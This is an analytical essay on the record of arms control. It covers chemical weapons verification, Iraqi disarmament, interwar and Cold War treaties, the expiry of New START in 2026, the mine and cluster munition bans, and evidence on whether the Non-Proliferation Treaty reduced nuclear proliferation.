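The allegations from Ukraine concern the use of tear gas, a much milder chemical, on a much larger scale. The treaty allows police to use tear gas but bars armies from using it as a weapon, partly because soldiers under attack cannot tell which gas they are breathing. Ukraine accuses Russian forces of dropping it into trenches to drive Ukrainian soldiers into the open and shoot them.

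The official findings have grown firmer. In May 2024 the OPCW considered the accusations "insufficiently substantiated". That November, laboratories working for it found CS, a common tear gas, in a grenade and in soil from a Ukrainian trench. The OPCW had identified the gas but not the army that dropped it, so the headline of Chemistry World's *OPCW confirms Russia likely used riot control agent CS gas in Ukraine* overstated the finding. An official investigation first linked the gas to Russian forces in November 2026. Quell (2026), in *Investigation concludes Russia used tear gas against Ukrainian troops*, reports that Ukrainian investigators, with OPCW help, traced one attack in September 2024 to a Russian drone, using a video from a pro-Russian channel among other evidence. Ukraine counts about 14,000 such incidents, including 3,000 in which soldiers needed medical care.

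Ukraine is a party to the war, and its totals are much less certain than the single case. Britain says OPCW staff confirmed that the investigators' methods met the organisation's standards. Russia denies using chemical weapons and accuses Ukraine of doing so. At the OPCW's annual conference that month, 34 countries and the European Union called for the organisation itself to identify the perpetrators, according to Reuters' *Dozens of countries call on Russia to halt alleged use*.

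The OPCW's staff may not start an investigation unless a member asks for one, as its head reminded members in the *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the 110th Session* (2025). The organisation is also short of money. Members had left about a quarter of the 2026 budget unpaid, and it told all its divisions to pause operational work from 1 December, according to TASS's *OPCW to partially suspend operations starting December 1* (2026).

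### Iraq, disarmed and disbelieved

Iraq had far less choice than the members of either treaty. As a condition of the 1991 ceasefire, the Security Council required Iraq to give up its nuclear, biological and chemical weapons and its longer-range missiles, and kept economic sanctions in place until it did. A UN commission called UNSCOM sent inspectors to find and destroy the weapons.

Iraq cheated at first, hiding parts of its nuclear programme and most of its biological one for years. Inspectors noticed that it was importing far more material for growing bacteria than its hospitals needed, and they extracted a partial confession in July 1995. A month later, Saddam Hussein's son-in-law defected after a family quarrel. Coe and Vaynman write that the hidden work came to light only because of his defection, which gives the inspectors slightly too little credit.

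By 1996, Iraq had suspended its weapons programmes, planning to revive them once sanctions ended, but it kept obstructing inspectors. Coe and Vaynman, drawing on work by the political scientist Gregory Koblentz, argue that Saddam no longer had weapons to protect and was protecting himself. The United States was trying to organise his overthrow. The CIA had placed people on inspection teams and reportedly used inspection visits to coordinate with coup plotters.

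The sites that inspectors most needed to see were also the most dangerous for Saddam to open. His palaces were big enough to hide a weapons programme, but he lived in them, and a visitor could learn how his guards worked. Inspectors wanted to question the staff of the Special Security Office because it was responsible for hiding the weapons programmes, but it was also responsible for keeping Saddam alive. Almost every visit that Iraq obstructed involved sites of this kind.

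That pattern alone does not prove the point, because a government with weapons to hide would probably have hidden them in the same places. The better evidence is that investigators found no such weapons programmes after the 2003 invasion, and that Saddam and his officials discuss on captured recordings whether the inspectors' latest request would endanger the regime.

American officials mostly took the obstruction as a sign of guilt. An invented example shows how much this mistake could matter. Suppose an official thinks Iraq is equally likely to have weapons programmes or not, and that a guilty Iraq would obstruct inspectors 90% of the time. If an innocent Iraq would do so only 10% of the time, obstruction should raise the official's confidence in its guilt from 50% to 90%. If an innocent but frightened Iraq would do so 80% of the time, that confidence should rise only to about 53%. Some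 intelligence analysts pointed out that Saddam might be worried about his safety. But Iraq had successfully hidden its programmes in the past, so the lack of direct evidence did not reassure American agencies. In 1997, 1999 and 2002 they concluded, almost entirely on presumption, that the programmes continued.

Coe and Vaynman also claim that, without the trade-off, Iraq could have accepted complete inspections and the war would not have happened. It is plausible that Iraq could have accepted them, but the claim about the war seems too confident. Inspectors returned in November 2002, entered palaces, and found no stockpiles, yet the United States invaded the following March. Four months of access may have been too short to undo a decade of suspicion, but the American government also wanted Saddam gone for other reasons, and had made that official policy in 1998.

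The effort in Iraq mostly succeeded at disarmament, but it failed badly at limiting harm. Years of sanctions hurt ordinary Iraqis, and then a war followed over weapons that no longer existed.

### What inspectors are good for

Inspectors seldom exposed secret cheating by themselves, as the main violations show.

| Violation | How it came to light |
|---|---|
| Soviet biological weapons | A fatal leak raised suspicions, and a defector confirmed them ten years later |
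| Iraqi biological weapons after 1991 | Inspectors spotted suspicious imports, and a defection led to much fuller admissions |
| Syria's undeclared chemical weapons | Inspectors doubted the declaration, but found the weapons only after the government fell |
| Novichok poisonings | The victims fell ill, and laboratories identified the poison |
| Tear gas in Ukraine | Ukraine collected samples and a video, and laboratories identified the gas |

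Inspectors were much better at confirming that states had destroyed what they declared, and at showing that a declaration didn't add up. Confirming destruction mattered because the United States and Russia would have been reluctant to destroy tens of thousands of tonnes of nerve gas and other agents on each other's word.

Counting known violations is a poor way to compare the two treaties, because inspectors and laboratories also expose violations. Suppose ten states cheat on a ban without inspectors, and outsiders catch 20% of them, while four states cheat on a ban that has inspectors, and outsiders catch 75% of them. The public would hear of two cheats under the first ban and three under the second, and might conclude that inspections lead to more cheating.

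Comparing one country's conduct under both treaties is more informative. Under the biological treaty, which had no inspectors, the Soviet Union secretly built a biological weapons industry. Under the chemical treaty, Russia destroyed about 40,000 tonnes of weapons in front of inspectors and apparently kept a small, deadly capability for assassinations. Using that capability is still murder, but it threatens far fewer people than a biological weapons industry does. In this case, verification does seem to go with better compliance, at least in the amount of weaponry involved.

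The comparison has obvious weaknesses. Russia in the 1990s was poorer than the Soviet Union had been, friendlier to the West, and partly dependent on foreign money to destroy its weapons. Chemical weapons may also have been easier to give up because gas masks reduce their effect. Scharre and Lamberth observe in their CNAS study that most successful bans cover weapons that are not very effective, but they warn against treating this as a rule.

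The violations fit that explanation fairly well. Assad used gas on people who had little protection and could not retaliate with gas. Tear gas is useful against men in a trench if it makes them run. States seem to have kept the ban best where gas was least useful to them, which suggests inspections cannot explain all of the difference. Syria and Iraq also accepted disarmament only under threat, and both lied about what they had. Inspections probably work best with governments that have decided to comply and want others to believe it.

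### Whether a broken ban is worth keeping

A critic could argue that these treaties restrain only the governments that would have behaved anyway, and make those governments less alert to the ones that cheat. The second claim has some support. Defence24 argues that Syria's entry into the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013 took international pressure off Assad while part of his programme stayed hidden. For a while, many governments treated the matter as closed.

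The first half is harder to defend. A government cannot use weapons that it no longer has, whatever its intentions. The attack on Ghouta in 2013 killed more than 1,400 people, by the count in Asharq Al-Awsat. Syrian forces carried out many chemical attacks after that, but none killed anything like as many, and the loss of 1,300 tonnes of chemicals is probably part of the reason. (Fear of air strikes is probably another.)

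The ban on biological weapons has worked better than its design would suggest. CBW Events notes that these weapons never became widespread, as many people had feared they would, and gives the treaty much of the credit. That is hard to prove, since many governments may never have wanted the weapons. But even a ban without inspectors forces a government to hide its weapons programme. The government cannot recruit openly, train its army with the weapon in public or boast about it to deter an enemy. The Soviet Union worked under these limits for twenty years, and a poorer or less secretive country would have found that harder.

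Governments also still behave as though the rules matter. Russia denies using gas in Ukraine and accuses Ukraine of using it, rather than claiming a right to use it. Denial is easy, but a government that thought the ban no longer mattered would have no reason to deny breaking it.

So the violations are a poor argument for abolishing either treaty, though they suggest limits to what such treaties can do. The Soviet biological programme did the United States no great harm, because the United States relied on nuclear weapons for its defence and had decided that it did not need biological ones. It could wait until 1989, 17 years after the signing, for a defector to provide the first solid proof. That delay would have been much too long with a weapon that let a cheat win quickly.

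## Whether agreements last when rivalry or technology changes

An arms agreement can end even if nobody cheats. Its term may run out, or a member may leave because a new rival or a new weapon has made the limits less useful to it. Since 1899, great powers have agreed to several famous limits on their own weapons, and most of these lasted between five and about thirty years.

### Balloons, bombers and submarines

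At a peace conference in The Hague in 1899, governments agreed not to drop projectiles from balloons for the next five years. They were unsure what aircraft would do and worried about undefended cities, though the CNAS history notes that nobody thought a bomb from a balloon hurt more than a shell from a cannon. The short term let governments sign without committing themselves for long on a technology they did not understand.

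The balloon ban lapsed on schedule, before anyone had a useful bomber. A second Hague conference renewed it in 1907, four years after the Wright brothers' first flight, but Germany, France, Russia, Italy and Japan did not join. In August 1914 a German airship bombed the Belgian city of Liège and killed nine civilians. Germany had stayed out of the renewed ban, and the conference's separate rule against bombarding towns covered only undefended ones, which excluded Liège because it was a fortress. Scharre and Lamberth nonetheless treat the attack as defiance of the Hague bans. The ban had failed before the war started, because several of the most important states had dropped out.

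By the 1930s governments feared bombers enough to discuss international control of aviation. At the disarmament conference that opened in Geneva in 1932, France proposed that states hand their heaviest bombers to the League of Nations and put large civil aircraft under international control, because airliners could be converted into bombers. A British draft of 1933 made abolishing all military aircraft an eventual goal, provided states could find a way to supervise civil ones, but it reserved the right to bomb "for police purposes" in outlying regions. The conference had found no way to supervise civil aircraft when Germany walked out that October.

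The wider talks on armies and air forces also had trouble with inspection. Coe and Vaynman find that Britain resisted inspectors because they might discover how weak its forces were, while France insisted on them because it could not otherwise be sure that Germany was still weaker. The atomic negotiators of 1946 faced much the same two problems, but with reactors instead of airliners.

That left only promises to spare cities. In September 1939 Britain, France and Germany all accepted President Roosevelt's appeal not to bomb civilians. Germany then bombed Warsaw, arguing that the city was defended and therefore a legal target. The following May, German bombers killed about 1,000 people in Rotterdam, though Allied newspapers reported 30,000 deaths. Britain began bombing oil, rail and factory targets inside German cities the same month. Little restraint remained by the time German crews hit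 central London by mistake that August.

The rules for submarines broke down in both world wars, for much the same reason. Under the traditional law of the sea, a warship had to warn a merchant ship and see its crew to safety before sinking it. German submarines mostly followed this rule in the first months of the First World War. But Britain had begun arming its merchant ships in 1913. It told the United States that these ships would never fire first, but told their captains to fire on any submarine that was obviously chasing them, so a submarine that surfaced to give a warning might not survive. After two years of hesitation, Germany declared unrestricted submarine warfare in January 1917.

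Governments nevertheless wrote the old rules into treaties in 1930 and 1936. On the day Britain declared war, Hitler ordered his navy to obey them, but he began making exceptions within weeks, partly because merchant ships could now radio a submarine's position to British warships. The United States had protested loudly about submarine attacks in the First World War, but within hours of the attack on Pearl Harbor in 1941, its navy ordered unrestricted submarine warfare against Japan.

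### The Washington Naval Treaty

In the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, five governments limited warships that already mattered a great deal to them, because they wanted to avoid a ruinously expensive building race. They capped the total tonnage of each navy's capital ships (battleships and battlecruisers) and of its aircraft carriers.

| Country | Capital ships (tons) | Aircraft carriers (tons) |
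|---|---|---|
| Britain | 525,000 | 135,000 |
| United States | 525,000 | 135,000 |
| Japan | 315,000 | 81,000 |
| France | 175,000 | 60,000 |
| Italy | 175,000 | 60,000 |

For capital ships this gives a ratio of 5 : 5 : 3 : 1.67 : 1.67. (Scharre and Lamberth give the common figure of 1.75 for France and Italy, which does not quite match the tonnages.) No new battleship could exceed 35,000 tons, and the five navies would begin none for ten years, with a few exceptions. Japan's navy had wanted 70% of the American tonnage and got 60%. It could accept this partly because Britain and the United States also promised not to fortify most of their bases in the western Pacific.

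The treaty had no inspectors and hardly needed any to count battleships, because each one took years to build in a large shipyard and required huge orders of armour and guns. Coe and Vaynman argue that spies could check the treaty's limits reliably, and that this is why it succeeded while broader talks between the wars failed. They are right about the number of ships, but spies were worse at judging their weight. Italy and Japan built cruisers well over the permitted weight, and foreign navies did not learn the full extent of the excess until later.

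Cruisers were also the biggest gap in the treaty. The treaty limited each cruiser to 10,000 tons and 8-inch guns but did not limit how many a navy could build, so the navies competed by building cruisers of almost exactly that size. A 1927 conference failed to extend the limits to smaller ships. Britain, the United States and Japan agreed on totals for cruisers, destroyers and submarines in London in 1930, eight years after the original treaty.

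Rivalry ended the system soon afterwards. Japan seized Manchuria in 1931 and increasingly expected that it would have to fight for its position in China. Its naval officers resented the ratio more each year. In December 1934 Japan gave the required two years' notice that it would leave. At a new conference in London, it then asked for naval equality with Britain and the United States, was refused, and walked out. The limits expired at the end of 1936.

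Britain, France and the United States signed another treaty that year, with an "escalator clause" that would raise the limits if Japan did not join. Japan did not join, and in 1937 it secretly began building the battleship *Yamato*, which was nearly twice the old maximum size.

### From missile defences to New START

The Cold War missile agreements also shifted competition to what they did not limit. The five-year interim agreement in SALT I, signed in 1972, froze launchers for land-based long-range missiles at 1,054 American and 1,618 Soviet, but did not limit the number of warheads on each missile. According to *What History Can Teach* (Cameron, 2020), the Nixon administration accepted fewer launchers than the Soviets because it expected to stay ahead in warheads, with about 3,200 on missiles that could each strike several targets.

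The strategist Thomas Schelling complained in 1985 that arms control had "gone off the tracks", because negotiators argued about numbers while the weapons became faster and more accurate. Cameron is more forgiving because he thinks new American weapons reassured allies such as West Germany, which then had less reason to want their own bombs. On that view the gaps in the agreements were useful, though it is hard to know what West Germany would have done without the new weapons.

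The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, also signed in 1972, banned nationwide missile defences and lasted thirty years. The United States announced its withdrawal in December 2001, and the treaty ended the following June. The stated reason was the danger of long-range missiles from North Korea and Iran, which had not worried the negotiators in 1972. Interceptors had also improved enough that stopping a handful of missiles seemed possible. American relations with Russia were unusually good at the time, so rivalry between the two countries was not the main cause.

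The INF Treaty of 1987 banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres, and the two countries destroyed about 2,700 of them. From 2007, Russia complained that the treaty did not restrict China. Russia also tested a missile that the treaty prohibited. The United States formally accused it of a violation in 2014, which Russia denied. Both governments suspended the treaty early in 2019, and the United States withdrew that August.

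The American government gave Russia's cheating as its reason for leaving the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty. But it had put up with the cheating for about five years, and American strategists were worried about Chinese missiles, so China probably influenced the decision. Since then both countries have returned to the missiles the treaty had banned. The United States sent a launcher for them to the Philippines in 2024, and Russia fired a new intermediate-range missile at Ukraine that November.

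New START, the last of the series, was the eighth strategic arms agreement between Washington and Moscow since 1972, by Knox's count in *Nuclear Weapons Without Limits* (2026). It limited each side to 1,550 deployed warheads on 700 missiles and bombers. They signed it in 2010 and extended it for five years in 2021. Inspections stopped in 2020 because of Covid-19 and never resumed. In February 2023 President Putin suspended Russia's participation over American support for Ukraine but promised to respect the limits, according to the Los Angeles Times' *A half-century of U.S.-Russian arms control ends* (2026).

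Russia seems to have roughly kept that promise. The US State Department thought Russia might have slightly exceeded the warhead limit during 2024, according to the Arms Control Association's *New START on the Brink*. Outside experts put each side's deployed warheads at about 1,700, but that need not mean a larger violation, because the treaty counted each bomber as one warhead, however many weapons it could carry, as The War Zone explains.

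The treaty expired on 5 February 2026. Putin had offered to keep its limits for another year if the United States did the same, but President Trump turned him down. In Fox News' *No limits, no inspections* (2026), Thomas DiNanno, the State Department official responsible for arms control, calls a treaty with only one other nuclear power "simply inappropriate" while China expands its arsenal. China may have about 1,000 warheads by 2030. Russia replies that if China is included, Britain and France should be too.

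Schneider (2026), in *No Extension of the New START Treaty?*, defends Trump's decision by arguing that Russia had already stopped carrying out the treaty, so an extension would have bound only the United States. This is a fair objection to a treaty without inspections, but a weaker one to Putin's offer, under which the United States could have dropped the limits as soon as Russia exceeded them. The main disagreement is whether 1,550 warheads are enough to deter Russia and China at once.

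### What the governments have done since February

For now, both governments say they are holding back. Days after the treaty expired, Sergei Lavrov, the Russian foreign minister, said that Russia would keep its forces steady if the United States did. DiNanno indicated that American forces would grow only "if directed by the President", according to the Arms Control Association's *Nuclear Disarmament Monitor*. In August the Russian newspaper Kommersant reported that the two governments were not discussing a successor. Daryl Kimball, head of the Arms Control Association, knew of no American breach of the treaty's limits then.

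Russia and the United States could each deploy more warheads quickly, because many of their missiles can carry more than they do now. Russia could add hundreds of warheads to the missiles and bombers it already deploys, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026). The US Air Force has said it could put several warheads on its land-based missiles and restore nuclear weapons to all 76 of its B-52 bombers, according to Developments Today's *Post-Treaty Nuclear Posture Shift*.

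On 19 November 2026, Trump, Putin and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, met in Shenzhen and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks, but set no limits or timetable. The Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) notes, as a possible sign of progress, that Xi did not repeat China's usual condition that the United States and Russia make deep cuts before it will negotiate. Kimball's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (Arms Control Association, 2026) calls the declaration "woefully insufficient" and notes that the five recognised nuclear powers have been holding such a dialogue since 2010 without tangible results.

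A modest deal is imaginable. The European Council on Foreign Relations' *From declaration to feasibility* suggests a voluntary limit of 700 deployed missiles and bombers for each of the three countries, a number China would be unlikely to reach even if it filled every launcher it has. China might accept this limit because it would give up almost nothing.

Weisiger (2024), in *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations*, gives two reasons why the great powers have not tried harder to renew arms control. First, their current leaders have never faced a scare like the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, and the danger feels less real with each year that passes without a nuclear war. Second, a government that looks eager for a treaty encourages its rival to demand more in return, such as concessions over Ukraine.

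### Land mines and cluster munitions

Governments can also make a treaty last by leaving out the states most likely to undermine it. By the mid-1990s there were more than 110 million land mines in 68 countries, even though an international protocol already required armies to mark their minefields or keep mines away from civilians. In 1997, a group of governments led by Canada gave up on regulating anti-personnel mines and banned them, without the United States, Russia or China.

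Another group did the same for cluster munitions, which scatter small bombs over a wide area, in the Oslo Process of 2007 and 2008. Wan and colleagues attribute its success to four rules. States had to accept the goal before joining the talks, worked to a two-year deadline, could settle disputes by voting, and let campaign groups take part. No country could veto the treaty, and by their count, 111 states signed it.

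These treaties require members to give up a weapon even if their enemies keep it. Russia's neighbours accepted this easily when Russia seemed weak and fairly friendly, but its invasion of Ukraine in 2022 changed their minds. Lithuania left the cluster munitions treaty in March 2025. Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania left the mine treaty that December, and Finland and Poland followed in early 2026. They said the military threat from Russia had grown and their armies might need mines to defend their borders.

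Ukraine could not leave in the same way, because a member at war when it gives notice remains bound until the war ends. In 2025 it instead announced that it was suspending the treaty, though the text does not provide for suspension.

The five countries that left, out of more than 160 members, were among those with the most use for mines. Their decision suggests that some of the treaty's apparent success came from countries that did not expect to fight. Norway is a partial counterexample because it also borders Russia and has stayed in, though its border is much shorter than Finland's. Scharre and Lamberth wrote in 2022 that multilateral treaties had held up while agreements between Washington and Moscow unravelled. That was slightly overstated even then, since Russia had abandoned the multilateral treaty on conventional forces in Europe by 2015, and it is less true now.

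### What ended each agreement

| Agreement | Signed or begun | Ended | Lasted | Main reasons for the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hague balloon declaration | 1899 | About 1905 | 5 years | Expiry date; most leading air powers rejected the 1907 renewal |
| Washington Naval Treaty | 1922 | 1936 | 14 years | Rivalry, at the first date when a member could leave |
| Submarine rules | 1930 | 1939 | 9 years | War, and technology that made the rules impractical |
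| Restraint on bombing cities | 1939 | 1940 | Under a year | War, inaccurate bombing and reprisals |
| Interim agreement on missile launchers | 1972 | 1977 | 5 years | Expiry date |
| ABM Treaty | 1972 | 2002 | 30 years | Missiles in other countries, and better interceptors |
| INF Treaty | 1987 | 2019 | 31 years | Russian violations, and Chinese missiles |
| New START | 2010 | 2026 | Nearly 16 years | Expiry date, the war in Ukraine and China's build-up |
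| Mine ban | 1997 | In force | 29 years so far | Five members have left because of Russia |
| Cluster munitions ban | 2008 | In force | 18 years so far | One member has left because of Russia |

Countries outside these agreements helped end the ABM Treaty, the INF Treaty and New START, and drove the recent departures from the mine ban. A treaty between the two strongest powers becomes less attractive to both as a third power catches up.

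### When a decade is enough

A treaty that lasts only ten years can still be worth having, but its value depends partly on what happens when it ends. Suppose an arms race carries a 1% risk of a disastrous war each year, and a treaty halves that risk for ten years. When the treaty lapses, both sides rush to catch up, and the risk rises to 2% a year for three years. Over the thirteen years, the total risk is about 10.5% with the treaty and 12.2% without it, so the treaty helped even though it didn't last. If the rush raised the risk above about 2.6% a year, both sides would have been safer with no treaty.

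The danger of such a rush depends on how fast states can rebuild. After the INF Treaty ended, they had to develop and produce new missiles. New START's limits are easier to reverse because the United States and Russia kept missiles with room for extra warheads. The Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath* credits New START and the two countries' own plans with significant reductions over 15 years, but warns that both countries may now plan for the worst.

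It also matters whether a treaty outlasts the danger it was meant to reduce. The INF Treaty was still in force when the Soviet Union collapsed, four years after signing it, and the confrontation ended. The naval limits saved five governments a great deal of money for 14 years, but the quarrel over China grew worse during that time, and the limits ended less than five years before Pearl Harbor.

Short treaties can also add up to a long period of restraint if governments keep replacing them. When the interim agreement on launchers expired in 1977, both superpowers said they would keep observing it while they negotiated, and they signed a successor two years later. Putin offered a similar arrangement for New START, without inspections, and the United States declined.

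## Whether the best-known successes were caused by governance

People who think governments can control technology usually name two treaties first: the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which took effect in 1970, and the Montreal Protocol on ozone-depleting chemicals, which took effect in 1989. Both have outlived the treaties that limited American and Russian missiles. Far fewer countries have nuclear weapons than experts once predicted, and the ozone layer is recovering. But the hardest of the five tests of success is whether governance caused the result, and the evidence on this is much better for ozone than for nuclear weapons.

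### The forecasts of the 1960s

In March 1963 President Kennedy told reporters that "15 or 20 or 25 nations" might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s. Four countries had them in 1963, and only five more have them today, as Bressler (2021) points out in *Has the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty Limited The Spread of Nuclear Weapons?*, an analysis for the think tank CSIS. The nine are the United States, Russia, Britain, France, China, India, Pakistan, North Korea and Israel.

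Kennedy's fear was common at the time. Carl Robichaud, who funds work on nuclear risk, describes the forecasts in the magazine Asterisk. A survey of studies from 1949 to 1964 found that an overwhelming majority treated the spread of the bomb as inevitable. A month before Kennedy spoke, his defence secretary had sent him a secret study listing eight countries that might have the bomb by 1973: China, Sweden, India, Australia, Japan, South Africa, Germany and Israel. China and Israel had it by then, India tested a device in 1974, and South Africa later built six bombs, so four of the eight eventually got the bomb. The study also expected many more countries to follow as bombs became cheaper, and that prediction was much further off.

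The forecasts were probably a poor guide to how many countries would have built a bomb without the treaty, so the treaty shouldn't get credit for the whole gap between 25 and nine. Forecasters mostly counted the countries that could build a bomb and assumed that they would. The British politician Denis Healey wrote in 1960 that no country with the physical ability had yet resisted the temptation. He based this on three countries, or four with France, which had tested its first bomb that February. He also overlooked Canada, which had worked on the wartime bomb project and never built a bomb of its own.

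### What the treaty exchanges

Under the NPT, the five countries that had tested a bomb before 1967 may keep their weapons. They promise not to help other countries get nuclear weapons and to negotiate "in good faith" towards disarmament, but the treaty sets no deadline. All other members promise never to acquire nuclear weapons and to let the IAEA inspect their nuclear plants, in return for help with civilian nuclear technology. Argentina called this "the disarmament of the disarmed", according to the Arms Control Association's *THE NPT AT 50*.

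The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty was weak in its early years. Robichaud compares it to a white picket fence, more a signal than a barrier. France and China did not join until 1992. Argentina, Brazil, India, Israel, Pakistan and South Africa also stayed out, and some of them had weapons programmes under way.

Under the treaty's inspection system, called safeguards, a government declares its nuclear material, and inspectors measure it and check that none is missing. For two decades they checked little beyond what governments had declared. Iraq had joined the treaty and was regularly inspected, yet after the 1991 Gulf War investigators found a bomb design and about 36 kilograms of highly enriched uranium there. The IAEA counts 25 kilograms as enough for a bomb, and arms control experts later concluded that Iraq might have been less than a year from its first test.

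The agency then began checking whether declarations were complete as well as correct. In 1997 it adopted the Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors more information and quicker access, but only in the roughly 140 states that have accepted it. Inspectors still largely missed the Syrian reactor that Israel bombed in 2007.

The treaty also lets a member come close to building a bomb without breaking any rule, by enriching uranium or extracting plutonium for peaceful purposes. A member may even withdraw material from inspection to fuel a nuclear submarine. The political scientist Jeffrey Kaplow argued in 2015 that using this exemption would amount to confessing to a weapons programme, but that a country such as Brazil could set a precedent by using it only to fuel submarines.

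### What the statistics can show

Researchers have tried to measure the effect of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty by comparing members with non-members. The political scientists Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu collected 13 such studies. Six found that membership was associated with less proliferation, and seven found mixed results or no significant relationship.

Governments choose whether to join, so these studies have the same selection problem as studies of other treaties. In the data, a government that never wanted the bomb looks the same as one that wanted it, signed under pressure from an ally and then decided a secret programme was too risky. The latter also has good reason to claim it never wanted the bomb. In a companion piece, *Statistically Identifying the NPT's Effect on Nuclear Proliferation*, Bressler concludes that the question may be impossible to settle with statistics.

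In 2016, Fuhrmann and Lupu made the best attempt to estimate whether the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty reduced the pursuit of nuclear weapons. They estimated how likely each country was to ratify the treaty in a given year from its observable features. They then paired each member with a non-member that looked very similar, and compared the two groups. The estimated probability that a country would pursue nuclear weapons in a given year was 6.65% outside the treaty and 1.14% inside it.

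The effect is very large, if it is real. Fuhrmann and Lupu calculated that an unmeasured factor would have to be quite powerful to reverse their finding. The obvious candidate is a secret desire for the bomb. Suppose that the treaty changes nothing, and that governments that secretly want the bomb pursue it in 10% of years while other governments never do. To produce the same figures, about two-thirds of non-members would have to want the bomb, but only about one in nine members.

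Such a lopsided split seems unlikely for countries in general, but less so for those that stayed out of the treaty longest. By the 1980s the holdouts included India, Israel, Pakistan, South Africa, Argentina and Brazil. Matching should correct for this, but it is harder when so few ordinary countries remain outside the treaty for comparison. The treaty probably reduced proliferation, but by less than the nearly sixfold difference in the estimates.

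Kaplow approaches the problem from another side. Using data on weapons programmes from 1968 to 2010, he found that members were more likely to pursue the bomb when there had been more violations in recent years. His book *Signing Away the Bomb* (2022) traces the same reasoning in Japan's deliberations about nuclear weapons. This is useful evidence, because it compares members with other members. If the treaty were merely a list of countries that did not want the bomb, cheating by one should make little difference to the rest. (A regional conflict could push several governments towards the bomb at once, though, and would produce the same pattern.)

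Two of Kaplow's other findings are less favorable to the treaty. With Robert Brown, he found that countries receiving IAEA help with the nuclear fuel cycle were more likely to seek weapons. The treaty's promise of peaceful nuclear help may therefore undermine its limits on weapons, or governments that already wanted a bomb may have asked for that kind of help. In 2024 he built statistical models of proliferation on some periods, tested them on others, and found that the causes had changed over time. The treaty's average effect, estimated largely from Cold War data, may therefore be a poor guide to its effect now.

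### The rival causes

The treaty alone does not easily explain why South Korea and Taiwan never built nuclear weapons. South Korea ratified it in 1975 while trying to buy a French plant that could extract plutonium, and dropped the purchase the next year under American pressure. Taiwan ratified it in 1970 but kept a secret weapons programme going until 1988, when the United States made it shut down the reactor involved. Both governments depended on American protection and could not risk losing it. The United States offered similar protection to its allies in Europe and elsewhere in Asia, and the Soviet Union suppressed nuclear ambitions among its own allies.

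Coe and Vaynman argued in 2015 that this collusion between the superpowers explains much of the treaty's Cold War record. Bressler replies that collusion cannot be the whole explanation, because France, China, Argentina and Brazil all joined after the Cold War ended, and the members made the treaty permanent in 1995.

Sanctions are harder to judge, because governments impose them mostly on countries that the threat of sanctions has failed to deter. Iran and North Korea both continued their nuclear programmes for years under sanctions. Any country that the threat persuaded not to seek a bomb would never have been sanctioned, so looking only at sanctioned countries makes sanctions seem less effective than they are. Robichaud finds a mixed record in the hard cases but thinks the threat deterred other countries. Military force has a mixed record too. Israel destroyed an Iraqi reactor in 1981,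 and Iraq responded with a larger and better hidden programme.

Technical difficulty explains little of why so few countries have nuclear weapons. Pakistan and North Korea both built them while poor, and Germany, Japan and Canada could have done so far more easily. Export controls did make the job slower and more expensive. After India's nuclear test in 1974, the main suppliers of nuclear equipment agreed on a list of items they would sell only under IAEA inspection, and later on wider guidelines. The network run by A. Q. Khan, a leading figure in Pakistan's bomb programme, still sold enrichment technology to several countries. Export controls are also a form of governance, and these rested partly on the Non-Proliferation Treaty, so the difficulty they added is not evidence that governance was unimportant.

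The strongest rival explanation is that most governments did not want the bomb. Robichaud thinks the vast majority of countries weighed the costs and benefits and decided against it. Sweden worked seriously towards a bomb in the 1950s, but the project had lost political support before the country signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) in 1968. Argentina and Brazil wound down their programmes as military rule ended, and in 1991 they set up a system to inspect each other, several years before either joined the NPT.

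Whether a government wants nuclear weapons depends partly on what it expects its neighbours to do. Argentina had less reason to want a bomb once it could check that Brazil was not building one. Treaties setting up nuclear-weapon-free zones, which began with Latin America in 1967, offer the same reassurance to whole regions. Governance therefore explains some of the lack of interest in nuclear weapons, but nobody has found a good way to measure how much.

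Together, the agreements, inspections, export controls and alliance deals very probably stopped several countries from getting nuclear weapons. The treaty's separate contribution is much less certain. It gave inspectors a legal right of entry and gave the United States a rule to cite when it pressured an ally, but the ally was usually responding to the US pressure.

### Countries that gave weapons up

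South Africa is the only country to have built its own nuclear weapons and then destroyed them. It dismantled its six bombs from 1989 and joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1991, and inspectors later checked that the bombs were gone. During those years Cuban troops were leaving Angola, and the Cold War and apartheid were ending. The government had lost its main reason for having the bomb, and may not have wanted to leave it to its successors. Joining the treaty was a respectable way to carry out a decision South Africa had made for other reasons.

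Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine inherited Soviet nuclear weapons in 1991 and gave them up in return for money and security assurances. Ukraine had the most, roughly 1,900 strategic warheads, although Moscow held the launch codes. Russia, one of the countries that had promised to respect Ukraine's borders, invaded in 2014 and again in 2022. Libya abandoned a nuclear weapons programme in 2003, and eight years later rebels with NATO air support overthrew its leader. It is debatable whether a bomb would have saved either government, but other governments can conclude that it would have, which makes it harder to persuade the next country to give up nuclear weapons.

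South Africa and Ukraine show that a government can give up nuclear weapons. They are weaker evidence against the claim that nobody gives up a decisive advantage, because South Africa had no enemy left to use its bombs against, and Ukraine could not have fired most of its missiles without years of work.

### The regime in 2026

Members of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) review it about every five years. The 2026 conference ended in New York on 22 May without an agreed document, the third failure in a row. *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (Flatoff and Kimball, 2026) reports that the talks broke down mainly over a sentence stating that Iran "can never seek, develop or acquire any nuclear weapons". The United States insisted on keeping the sentence, but Iran rejected it and wanted the document to condemn the American and Israeli attacks on its nuclear sites.

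The president of the conference, Do Hung Viet of Vietnam, had already cut the draft from 13 pages to eight in search of agreement. The cuts removed references to North Korea's weapons and to the Ukrainian nuclear plant that Russia occupies, as well as calls for a successor to New START and for promises not to use nuclear weapons first, according to the United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026). The five recognised nuclear powers, which agree on little else, worked together to remove specific commitments to disarm.

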